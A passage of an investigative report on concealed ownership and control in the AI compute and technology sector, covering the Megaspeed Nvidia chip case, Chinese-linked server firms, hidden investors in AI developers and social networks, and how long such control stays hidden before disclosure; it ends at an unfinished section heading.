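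In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Indirect sales matter because Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and other partners. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. On 24 June US agents and Singapore police carried out a check at Megaspeed and interviewed Huang. The joint statement describes the person interviewed as the company's chief executive. Huang had left its board 19 months earlier.

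The ministry says Singapore first learned of US interest in Megaspeed through this check, The Straits Times reports in *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. According to the Arabic summary, US officials raised their concerns with Singapore soon after the September 2024 visit. The ministry's account is probably the better guide to what the police knew, because it is first-hand and gives a date, but US officials could have informally warned another part of the government.

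The police had impounded Huang's passport but returned it on 26 February 2026, after concluding that there was insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence over inaccurate declarations about the servers. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed. The ministry said the difficulty was partly due to limited cooperation from the server maker Supermicro and a lack of help from the US. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation.

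Trade records later revealed another of Huang's companies. VFO Health and Beauty, which she owned, dates from 2018 in Hong Kong. By 2024 it had changed its name twice and was supplying Nvidia-branded networking equipment. Of the 105 trade entries for VFO as a seller, 90 name Megaspeed's Indonesian company as the buyer and 10 name Speedmatrix, so Huang may have been on both sides of some of these deals. (One consignment can produce several entries, so there were probably fewer than 105 shipments.)

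Huang transferred her VFO shares in April 2025 to Linden Vale, another British Virgin Islands company, and resigned as a director on 23 June, the day before the check at Megaspeed. It is not publicly known whether she owns Linden Vale. It has the same address as Huang Le Limited, but many companies in the British Virgin Islands can share one address.

### Five totals that measure different things

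The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products. Within days Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate the company, including its ownership. In his letter, as described in Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025), he alleged that Megaspeed may have used shell companies to send restricted technology to China. Newsmax calls 7Road a state-owned cloud company, but corporate records show a listed gaming group, although others have reported that it had ties to the state. Newsmax also says that Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia that summer, after governments in the region tightened their controls. The public learned only in November 2026 that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list.

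According to Crypto News Navigator, Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records in December 2025 to show that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware since its launch in 2023, including 136,000 graphics processors. That is about $34,000 per processor, a plausible price if it includes a share of the server. Bloomberg also found a gap between the imports and the hardware in use, which Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes as a gap between the imports and the declared capacity of Megaspeed's data centres.

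Nvidia replied that it had inspected the data centres several times and that all the chips were there, Thairath Online reported. If Nvidia checked the chips against the customer's own inventory, the check wouldn't reveal any that the customer had left off the list. But the customs total could be too high, because it may count a machine twice if it left the country and came back. This is a real possibility, since 13 trade entries show equipment going from Megaspeed's Indonesian company to VFO, the reverse of the usual direction. Bloomberg itself reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

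The internal documents that Reuters reviewed a year later gave a much larger figure, $13.3 billion. They cover equipment orders, customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts*, a repost of the Reuters story. The figures in circulation therefore measure different things:

| Total | What it counts | Where it comes from |
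|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | Nvidia products that Megaspeed had acquired | The New York Times, October 2025 |
| Almost $3 billion | Megaspeed's total assets in 2024 | Company accounts in Singapore |
| About $4.2 billion | Apex's advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies | Reuters, 2026 |
| At least $4.6 billion | Nvidia hardware imported up to November 2025 | Customs records, in Bloomberg |
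| $13.3 billion | Contracts and other transactions approved in 2024 and 2025 | Internal documents, in Reuters |

The customs total is the best available estimate of what arrived. Some of the $13.3 billion may never have turned into hardware, especially since Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, about six months before the period ended. Some of it may also be counted twice, because a customer's deposit can pay for an equipment order.

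Two entries involving Apex suggest how this worked. One records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and the other records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million per system. At that price, each system is probably a whole rack, such as the 72-chip GB200 racks that Megaspeed advertises, and 440 of those would contain 31,680 chips. If both entries refer to the same kind of system, the deposit was roughly the full price of the machines, which would mean that Alibaba's subsidiary provided the money for hardware that Megaspeed owned on paper.

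This could matter legally because Chinese companies could often rent restricted chips in overseas data centres until the US tightened its rules in November 2026, but US rules from 2023 aimed to stop shipments of chips acquired on their behalf. Both Apex entries amended an agreement to supply computing power, so on paper Apex was renting. Someone could argue that a customer who puts up the whole price has in effect bought the machines. Others could respond that large customers often pay in advance for scarce capacity and that a refundable deposit is not a purchase. The documents don't settle this, identify who used the computing power or show any hardware reaching China.

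### The Entity List decision

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026.

The government filed the rule on 23 November and scheduled it for publication in the Federal Register, the official journal, two days later, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. The listing took effect on filing, though some accounts date it to 25 November. The rule cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced computing products, but it doesn't state that any of the seven diverted a chip.

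The US blacklist includes Megaspeed's parent Swiftdata, Alibaba's Apex, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, Megaspeed (Thailand) and PT Megaspeed International. It also gives 7Road International as another name for Megaspeed, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. This helps an exporter recognize the company if its customer files contain only the old name.

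"PT Megaspeed International" is harder to identify because it could mean either Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Megaspeed International Sdn Bhd, or its Indonesian one, PT Megaspeed International Indonesia. "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company, but The Straits Times counts the entry as one of three companies on the list that are in Malaysia. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reported that Malaysia's trade ministry says only two of the seven are Malaysian. The list omits Megaspeed's Australian and US subsidiaries and Huang's former company VFO, now called Pine Vale.

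People also disagreed about how much the listing would achieve. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, pointed out that it lacks "Footnote 4", which extends a listing to foreign-made goods that rely on US technology. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so McGuire thought the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to them. A Commerce Department spokesperson rejected this, saying that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The department seems to have the better argument about the most powerful chips, because a separate US rule already covers them worldwide, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. Less powerful chips made abroad might still not be covered.

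### Allegations and denials

The records show who held Megaspeed's shares, that Apex had a claim on Speedmatrix's equipment, and that very large quantities of Nvidia hardware arrived in Malaysia and Indonesia. The evidence for Huang's continuing role comes from statements by Singapore's ministry and by Megaspeed itself. The main allegation, that Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China, remains unproven. Reuters found servers in Shanghai and Wuhu listed in China's registry of secured loans. They belonged to companies connected with Huang's family and associates, but nobody has traced them to Megaspeed's imports.

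The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation but had not charged Megaspeed by late November 2026. The two departments said in their joint statement that they had charged 17 defendants in six other chip-smuggling investigations.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it complies with US export controls and has hired an American law firm to count its processors. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted chips in breach of US restrictions and disputes its listing, according to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*.

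Nvidia has said that it found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed is owned and operated entirely outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. The claim about shareholders fits the public register, which leads to Tan, but it doesn't address control or financing, the questions that involve Huang and Alibaba. On 29 October 2026 Jensen Huang called Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed "normal and not unusual". That is hard to reconcile with the "no sell" list, although a supplier might cut off a customer as a precaution during an inquiry.

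Beijing has said the claim that Alice Huang is a spy is groundless, and a foreign ministry spokesperson called the US actions an abuse of export controls, according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore’s Megaspeed*. The Justice Department has not reached a conclusion on the spying claim.

### Aivres

One of Megaspeed's suppliers was Aivres, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. It used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent. In March 2023 the US put Inspur group companies in China on the Entity List, and the California subsidiary changed its name, according to CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*. In late November 2026 Nvidia's website still listed Aivres as an "elite" partner, the highest tier.

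Records therefore showed who Aivres's parent was, despite the new name. US officials knew that Inspur's subsidiaries were a problem, and in March 2025 they added six more of them to the Entity List, as Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reported. One of the six had earlier moved its registered address about two kilometres away from its parent's, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. Aivres was not among the six, possibly because a sale to a company in California is not an export.

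The New York Times analysed trade records from April 2024 to February 2026 and found that Aivres had shipped technology worth at least $5.6 billion to Southeast Asia, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. The chips went to two companies in Malaysia, Megaspeed and Aolani, which provided cloud services to Alibaba and to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The trade records show exports to Southeast Asia, although the headline of Free Press Journal's *Inspur Group Allegedly Bypassed US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) says the technology went to China. Some of the same servers are probably counted in both this $5.6 billion and Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports, so the two figures can't simply be added together.

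A Blackwell chip could be sold within the United States, leave California in a server from a Chinese-owned company, and end up in Malaysia running work for a Chinese customer. Each company in the chain might know only the next one. In December 2026 Nvidia told Reuters that it was finishing a review of Aivres and did not plan to sell to it, according to Expert's *Reuters раскрыл связанные с чипами Nvidia сделки Megaspeed на $13,3 млрд*. The group had first been listed more than three and a half years earlier.

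### RiCloud AI

RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, was even easier to trace because its Shenzhen-based parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and has to publish regular reports. RiCloud AI had become an Nvidia partner by December 2025, just 10 weeks after it was incorporated, and has since become a "preferred" partner with priority access to advanced chips. Nvidia did not answer CBS's questions about its background checks.

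C4ADS, a non-profit that uses public data to investigate smuggling and sanctions evasion, examined the ownership records for CBS. Yuxing's chief executive, Cong Yu, has a degree from a university run by the Chinese military. Its chairman, Li Qiang, used to chair Global Switch, the data-centre operator that Australia's defence department dropped in 2024 over security concerns. He is probably the Li Qiang whose personal stake appears in AidData's record of the Global Switch loan, though the name is common.

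One of RiCloud AI's customers, Agencia Comercial Spirits, is a small whisky importer in Taiwan that had a net income of $609,000 in 2025. It agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for $120 million. In 2026, after Li became its chairman, it committed between $488 million and $598 million to AI data centres. If CBS is right, Li chairs both Agencia and RiCloud AI's parent. A list of RiCloud AI's owners wouldn't show this link, because it is through directors, not shareholders.

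The US government has not accused RiCloud AI or Yuxing of wrongdoing, and neither RiCloud AI nor Aivres is on the Entity List. A stranger could have found the owners of RiCloud AI and Aivres in public documents, so those owners were overlooked rather than hidden. RiCloud AI is exempt from the US register of beneficial owners, but a stock-exchange filing reveals much about who owns it.

Whether a seller has a Chinese parent company is also a poor guide to smuggling by itself. CBS linked Greg Lui, a California businessman charged with smuggling chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore, to the server maker 2CRSi. Because 2CRSi's parent is French, checking who owned the seller would have raised no alarm. Lui has pleaded not guilty. 2CRSi has not been accused of wrongdoing and says it reported the customer to the authorities itself.

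### Nvidia's sales by customers' headquarters

Nvidia's accounts used to make customers like these hard to identify because the company broke down its sales by billing location, the place where it sent the invoice. On that basis, nearly half of its 2024 chip sales went to the US, 18% to Singapore and 13% to China. In November 2025 Nvidia switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, which showed that another $7.9 billion of the 2024 billings came from companies headquartered in China.

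The chips behind the $7.9 billion may have gone to countries other than China, and the sales may have been legal. A Chinese company can have its Singapore office invoiced for servers in Malaysia, and Nvidia can sell some products to Chinese customers without a special licence. The new method is better than the old one for judging who the customers are, but no better for determining where the chips are or who uses them.

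It may also still undercount Chinese owners. CBS reports that Nvidia classifies its sales to RiCloud AI as American because the buyer is a company in San Jose. If Nvidia classified sales by the headquarters of the ultimate parent, these would count as Chinese, and it would only have to trace RiCloud AI's ownership up to Yuxing to do so.

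## Undisclosed investors in technology companies and AI developers

Some owners of AI developers are funds that keep their investors' names private. An investor in a developer may get a share of the profits, inside information, votes or a seat on the board. Contracts can grant any of these without the others, so identifying a hidden investor doesn't show whether that investor has any influence.

### Russian state money in Twitter and Facebook

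The closest precedent comes from the Paradise Papers of 2017. People in the industry already knew that the Russian investor Yuri Milner had bought large stakes in Facebook and Twitter between 2009 and 2011, mainly through his fund DST Global. But ICIJ's *Kremlin-owned Firms Linked to Major Investments in Twitter and Facebook* revealed that two companies owned by the Russian state, VTB Bank and a subsidiary of the energy group Gazprom, had helped finance the deals.

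The Twitter money is easier to trace. In July 2011, VTB paid at least $191 million for the vast majority of the shares in DST Investments 3, an Isle of Man company. That month, Milner used the company to finance nearly half of DST Global's stake in Twitter. The Isle of Man's public company registry recorded VTB's investment, so VTB was partly an overlooked investor, but a reader would also have had to know that DST Investments 3 was connected to Twitter.

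Only a leak revealed the source of the Facebook money. Gazprom Investholding, the subsidiary, lent money to Kanton Services, a British Virgin Islands company that held shares in one of the companies through which DST Global bought into Facebook. The loans totaled hundreds of millions of dollars and appeared in the Panama Papers, according to *What the "Paradise Papers" missed* (Henni, 2017). Leaked records also showed that in 2009 an associate of Alisher Usmanov owned all of Kanton's shares. Usmanov, a billionaire, ran Gazprom Investholding for more than a decade and was a major investor in Milner's funds.

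The loan to Kanton is the weakest part of the evidence for this chain. Gazprom Investholding confirmed that it had made loans but said they were for general corporate purposes, and Milner pointed out that Kanton could have paid for its investment with other money. A forensic accountant who reviewed the documents for ICIJ concluded that Gazprom was backing Kanton. These accounts are compatible, because a loan that covers a company's other expenses frees its own money for investing. The evidence shows that a state company financed an investor in the Facebook deal, but it doesn't show that state money paid for the Facebook shares.

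Milner acknowledged VTB's part in the Twitter deal and said that less than 5% of his firm's funding had come from Russian government institutions. He said he had not known of any link to Gazprom until reporters asked him. DST Global said VTB was one of 40 passive investors in the fund that bought into Twitter. VTB's role was larger than that suggests, since the company it mostly owned had financed nearly half the stake.

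The better defence is that DST Global itself had no say in the companies it invested in. Milner's policy was to refuse votes and board seats, which let him invest in competing companies. VTB had no control over DST Global either. On the available evidence, VTB gained only a profit. ICIJ found no indication that the Kremlin gained influence over Twitter or Facebook, or inside information about them.

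Henni, who edited a news service on Russian technology, doubted that the Kremlin had even wanted influence. DST Global sold its shares soon after the two companies went public, even though Russia's leaders by then had a much clearer idea of how social networks could be used in politics. The timing is a good argument against a long-term plan. It doesn't exclude subtler influence, such as a fund manager wanting to keep a large backer happy, but nobody has produced evidence of any. Henni also noted that a Russian state fund had invested in Dropbox and Shazam through an ordinary American venture fund. His news service had reported such investments for years, with little reaction.

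### The Canyon Bridge bid for Lattice

In November 2016 Canyon Bridge, a new private equity firm in California, agreed to buy the American chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor for $1.3 billion. Canyon Bridge's Chinese backing was public when the deal was announced (Toh, 2016), but few people knew how directly the money came from the Chinese government.

Reuters traced Canyon Bridge's money to the Chinese government within the month, in a story Fortune carried as *Chinese Government Money Helped Canyon Bridge Acquire U.S. Chip Maker* (2016). Lattice had reported in a filing to the US securities regulator that Canyon Bridge's only investor was a unit of China Venture Capital Fund. The website of China Reform Holdings, a Beijing company, listed that fund as one of its units. Filings in China's company register showed that the sole shareholder of China Reform Holdings was the State Council, the top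 decision-making body of the Chinese government.

All of these documents were public, and Canyon Bridge's law firm had said that most of the money came from the China Reform Fund. The reporters therefore needed somebody who could search the Chinese register rather than a leak. They also found that China Reform Holdings owned part of an investment company belonging to China's main space contractor. This drew attention in Washington, but a shared shareholder is weak evidence that technology would pass between two companies.

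Canyon Bridge tried to convince the US review committee, CFIUS, that it would run Lattice without influence from the Chinese state, according to China Economic Review. It submitted the deal for review three times. President Trump blocked the deal in September 2017. Scrutiny had grown after the Reuters report, according to Fortune (2017).

Canyon Bridge, whose only investor was state-owned, was buying all of Lattice, including every vote and board seat. CFIUS's definition of control includes power that has not been used, so Canyon Bridge's promise of independence, even if sincere, could give only limited reassurance. VTB's money, by contrast, had funded a minority stake without votes.

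### DeepSeek's investors in the Chinese register

The unusually informative company records of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek show how much a person's direct stake in a company can differ from their control of it. Exovera's *DeepSeek (深度求索)* (2025) identified a partnership called Ningbo Chengen as the company's registered investor. In April 2026 the founder, Liang Wenfeng, raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%, leaving the partnership with 66%. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital* put his effective ownership at 84.3%. That implies he owned about 76% of the partnership, since 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.76 is roughly 0.84.

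DeepSeek then raised about 51 billion yuan from outside investors and Liang himself. According to The Information, as summarised in The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang managed. They got no votes and could not sell for five years. The exception was a state fund for the AI industry, which invested directly, with votes and no lock-up.

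CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) concluded that anyone doing business with DeepSeek is effectively dealing with Liang and Beijing. The vote alone doesn't support that conclusion. WireScreen, a company that sells Chinese ownership data, put the state fund's stake at 0.28% and Liang's at 81.6% in *Built and Owned* (2026). A 0.28% vote can't block anything Liang wants unless the fund also has a veto in an unpublished contract. The Chinese government has other ways to influence a company in Hangzhou that don't require shares.

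The second round, of about 105.5 billion yuan, brought in many more investors, but DeepSeek did not announce who they were. On 30 October 2026, The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported, from details it had obtained, that they included powerful state-backed institutions. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that around three weeks later the company register showed 31 new partners in Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership that holds 17.265% of DeepSeek. These investors have no votes in DeepSeek either.

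Multiplying each investor's share of the partnership, as given by 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, by 17.265% gives its economic interest in DeepSeek:

| Partner in Hangzhou Chengyan | Share of the partnership | Economic interest in DeepSeek | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 9.5653% | 1.65% | Investor without votes |
| CATL, a battery maker | 9.5653% | 1.65% | Investor without votes |
| China Mobile, a state company | 7.6522% | 1.32% | Investor without votes |
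| Hangzhou Chengce, 99% owned by Liang | 0.0001% | Under 0.00002% | General partner, which runs the partnership |

Hangzhou Chengce, the smallest partner in the table, makes the decisions, but a list of DeepSeek's largest investors would leave it out. Tencent is not among DeepSeek's registered shareholders, and its name is also missing from the list of partners because it invested through a subsidiary, Shanghai Hengxiu. CATL's stake is split between three funds.

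Liang's own stake fell from 81.65% to 67.4%, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) found in the official register that DeepSeek's registered capital had grown from 16.45 million to 19.92 million yuan. That increase alone would dilute his stake to 67.4% (81.65% × 16.45 / 19.92), so Liang seems to have added little or no money of his own this time.

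刘 reported that state capital supplied 27% of the second round. If so, it bought between 4% and 5% of DeepSeek, over ten times as much as the state fund held in August. But the new stake would be a poor measure of the state's influence because it came without votes.

### State money and an offshore parent at Moonshot

The Beijing company of Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, has 13 direct shareholders, none of them a government body. WireScreen traced the investors behind each shareholder and found 18 government bodies with a combined stake of 18.1%. The largest of these stakes was the national pension fund's, at 7.4%, and the smallest was 0.1%.

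How much this matters depends partly on whether the 18 should be counted as one investor. They include city governments as far apart as Shenzhen and Yangzhou, which invested through various funds and may not know what the others hold. WireScreen added their stakes together, which makes sense if they are all regarded as arms of one state. But even the combined 18.1% is an economic interest, and the managers of the intermediate funds probably cast the votes. WireScreen has a commercial interest in showing that Chinese share registers need interpretation, although its reasoning is sound.

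The state's share may be easier to find than that of Alibaba, Moonshot's best-known investor. Estimates of Alibaba's stake run from the mid-teens to 36%, and neither company has confirmed either figure. Many Chinese start-ups have a parent company in the Cayman Islands, where foreign investors hold their shares. The parent files nothing in China, so the Chinese register covers only the company beneath it. Outsiders generally see the parent's shareholders only if it lists on a stock exchange or one of its investors has to report the holding.

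### X, OpenAI and Anthropic

The known American cases have less to do with foreign states, and the public lacked different information in each. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X, but the public did not have a full list of his fellow investors. Former employees sued X over unpaid arbitration fees. X told the court that X Holdings owned all of X and that no listed company held 10% or more of either company, according to Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Anoke v. X Corp*. When the employees demanded more information, X filed a list of shareholders under seal.

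In August 2024, a judge unsealed a list of X's investors at the request of a journalist, Jacob Silverman. X had argued that people who invest in a private company expect their names to stay private, Business Insider reported. The list contained nearly 100 names, including the Twitter founder Jack Dorsey and the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal. X appealed and lost a year later because the list had already spread across the internet.

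The Independent's *Court documents reveal Diddy invested in X in the Elon Musk era* shows that many of the listed shareholders are funds, so identifying the people behind them would require another search. The list is also an uncertain guide to who invested in xAI, Musk's AI developer. Fortune (2024) described X Holdings as the parent of both X and xAI, but a list of X Holdings' shareholders would not include anyone who had invested in xAI directly. Being on the list also does not show that an investor had a board seat or any influence over Musk.

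Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other AI companies. The fund had raised $175 million from outside partners such as Microsoft, and OpenAI itself was not an investor, according to ThePrint. Altman's ownership was unusual and had attracted questions before a filing with the securities regulator on 29 March 2024 showed that he no longer owned or controlled the fund (Reuters, in The Star's *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund*, 2024). Control passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund.

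OpenAI told Axios that the original structure was temporary and that Altman had no financial interest in it, according to Quartz. If that is right, he could choose the investments but had no share in the profits, which is the opposite of VTB's position. The arrangement also gave him no stake in OpenAI, although headlines about Altman "owning" an OpenAI fund could suggest that it did.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its sister trading firm invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. Anthropic openly named FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as the lead investor, but the source of the money was not public. It became clear that FTX had been spending its customers' deposits only after the exchange collapsed that November and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. A complete register of Anthropic's owners would have included the right name but would not have revealed the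 problem, because finding it would have required FTX's own accounts.

### Why so little is public

A private company can choose its investors and negotiate with each one, so it does not need to inform the public as a listed company does. Investors often prefer secrecy too, because competitors can learn from disclosures where those investors are putting their money. An investor who wants even more privacy can invest through a fund.

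Companies disclose much more about their owners when they go public. According to Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, a company belonging to the seven founders has a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* also lists how many shares each founder holds. Strategic partners mostly hold shares without votes, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Votes can understate the influence of investors that also rent computing power to AI developers, because the rental contract may give them more influence than their shares do.

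State investors can be especially hard to find. *A Police HQ, Wind Farms, and Natural Gas* (Gercama, Stocks and Baquero, July 2026) identified 28 Luxembourg companies linked to the agency that manages China's foreign reserves. After a Belgian newspaper found three holding companies, the reporters searched for others with the same shareholders and directors. Seven companies in the British Virgin Islands owned the 28, or had until recently. The islands' new register of beneficial owners exempts companies in which a foreign government holds a majority stake, so even full access to it might not have helped. The reporters found the link in annual reports and stock-exchange listings in Luxembourg and the UK.

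One of the agency's stakes was about 1% of Vauban Infra Fibre, a French fibre-optic company that also runs data centres. A stake that small gives almost no power over the company. ICIJ's China Capital investigation of the bank ICBC has even less to do with ownership. Its most relevant finding shows who would help Huawei in a crisis. *About the China Capital investigation* (Starkman, 2026) reports that the bank rushed $1.3 billion in "emergency cash" to Huawei in 2019.

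### What investment review can demand

Governments can get information that journalists can't. CFIUS can question the parties about a fund's investors and their rights, and US law keeps the answers confidential. In the Lattice case, a person close to the deal told Reuters that the companies would disclose every source of Canyon Bridge's capital to US regulators. The committee may therefore have known more than the newspapers, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

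The public rarely learns how a difficult review ended. According to the law firm Akin Gump, companies that expect a refusal typically withdraw before CFIUS makes a formal recommendation to the president, to avoid bad publicity. The Lattice deal is well documented partly because the companies persisted until the president had to decide. The number of blocked deals is therefore far lower than the number that worried the committee.

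Confidential powers also work only if the committee knows there is a foreign investor to ask about. Josh Birenbaum of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The dangerous national security shell company game* (2026) that anonymous American companies defeat the system for this reason. Lattice, one of his examples, is a poor one because Canyon Bridge's Chinese funding was public from the beginning. His other examples are better, including a Bermuda shell company that bought an insurer serving CIA and FBI staff. The shell company's Chinese owners were discovered by accident.

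The US government has proposed a "Known Investor Program" to collect ownership details from low-risk foreign investors. Birenbaum objects that it would check the investors least likely to hide anything. The programme could give officials more time to review others, but it would not help them find an investor who never files. A passive stake like VTB's might escape review even if officials knew about it.

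## How long hidden control stays hidden

Exposing a hidden owner achieves little if the owner has already sold the stake or finished using the chips. Four dates matter: when the control begins, when an authority first suspects it, when the public learns of it, and when someone acts on it. The disclosure delay is the time from the start of concealed control to its first public exposure. It doesn't measure when officials found out. They may have suspected the owner for years by then, or they may first learn of it from a newspaper.

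### Dates in the known cases

| Case | Control or stake begins | An authority suspects or knows | The public learns | Something is done | Disclosure delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Huang and Megaspeed | March 2023 | 2024 | October 2025 | June 2025: Nvidia stops selling; November 2026: Entity List | 31 months |
| Alibaba's claim on Megaspeed's equipment | June 2024 | Not known | May 2026 | November 2026: Entity List | 23 months |
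| Leased servers linked to Huang's family and associates | May 2024 | Not known | November 2026 | Nothing known | 30 months |
| Meta and the data centre in Piqua | By November 2025 | City officials knew, under an NDA | April 2026 | By August 2026: the city confirms the name | At least 5 months |
| Investors in X | October 2022 | A court had a sealed list | August 2024 | Nothing known | 22 months |
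| Canyon Bridge's bid for Lattice | November 2016 (bid only) | CFIUS reviewed the bid | November 2016 | September 2017: the president blocks it | Under a month |
| VTB's money in Twitter | July 2011 | Not known | 2017 | Nothing known | About 6 years |
| Gazprom's loans and Facebook | 2009–2011 | Not known | 2017 | Nothing known | 6–8 years |
| Iceland's prime minister and Wintris | 2009 | Not known | April 2016 | April 2016: he says he will step down | About 7 years |
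| Chinese parents of Aivres and RiCloud AI | 2023 (new name) and 2025 | March 2023, for Aivres's parent | On file throughout | December 2026: Nvidia does not plan to sell to Aivres | None on paper |

Some of these dates are debatable. Megaspeed reached the press 31 months after it got its new name and a parent company in the British Virgin Islands, and the Entity List after 44 months. But Huang sat openly on its board until November 2023. If the concealment began when she left, the press took 23 months to report it.

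The authorities were well ahead of the public in this case, as the US official visited Megaspeed's data centre in September 2024, 13 months before the first press report. The Commerce Department now starts from a presumption that it will refuse any licence to export controlled goods to the company, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), but it adopted this policy 26 months after the visit.

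VTB's investment in Twitter through DST Global became public too late for anyone to act on it. ICIJ noted that DST Global had already sold its stake when the US sanctioned VTB in 2014. The public learned of the bank's role about three years later.

The nine measurable delays have a median of 30 months. This isn't a good estimate for hidden owners in general, because the cases aren't a random sample. The three longest delays all involve the Panama Papers or the Paradise Papers, whose files go back many years. No AI compute case has a delay longer than 31 months, but few people were buying AI chips on this scale before 2023, so a much longer delay was hardly possible.

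### Studies of other secrets

Nobody seems to have measured, across a large number of cases, how long owners stay hidden. The closest studies cover whistleblowing, fraud, bribery and price-fixing, and they don't all measure the same interval.

Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of them. In the 19 ongoing cases with a known end date, it lasted a median of 3 years and a mean of about 7. The upper quartile was 8 years, and the wrongdoing in two cases lasted 26 and 38 years.

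At least two-thirds of the 30 whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, and half first reported it inside their own organisation. Much of the delay therefore probably came before they discovered the wrongdoing, or after a first report that led to no action.

These figures measure how long the wrongdoing went on, which is not quite how long it stayed secret. An organisation may stop years before anyone finds out, or continue after the wrongdoing becomes public. The sample is also small, mostly American and limited to whistleblowers who became well known.

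Fraud inside companies comes to light much faster. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third lasted six months or less, and 5% lasted more than five years.

Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, and those by owners and executives 23. Owners and executives are probably the better comparison for hidden owners, since they can decide what goes into the records. Even so, an employer can search its own accounts and has a strong reason to do so, while an outsider trying to find out who owns a data-centre company has no such access to its books. Frauds caught by surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of 6 months, compared with 24 for those the organisation first heard of from the police.

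Bribery cases take longer, although the available figures measure the time to punishment, not discovery. The OECD (2014), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, analysed 427 penalties for bribing foreign officials. Cases that ended in 2013 took an average of 7.3 years from the last criminal act to the penalty, up from 2.0 years in 1999. Part of this rise is probably an artefact, because many countries made foreign bribery a crime only around 1999 and so had no old cases to punish at first. The 7.3 years also include investigations and appeals but leave out the time when the bribery was still going on, so the figure is a better indication of how slowly governments act than of the disclosure delay.

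Researchers have studied cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices, more thoroughly. Harrington and Wei report in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration* that most studies find discovered cartels lasted five to seven years on average. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* found an average of four years for the 120 cartels that Brazil's competition authority punished up to 2022. About a fifth of those lasted less than three months.

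Harrington and Wei estimate that a cartel has a 17% chance of ending in any given year, which implies an average life of about six years. But many cartels end because their members fall out, so discovery accounts for only part of the 17%. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimate that US authorities have at most a 13–17% chance per year of bringing a case against a cartel. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019), in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, put the upper limit for Spain at 10.7%.

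Cartel members also have a reason to betray one another, because many authorities reduce or waive the penalty for a member that confesses. A nominee or lawyer usually has no comparable reason to betray a hidden owner, so hidden ownership could well last longer than a cartel.

### A constant chance of exposure

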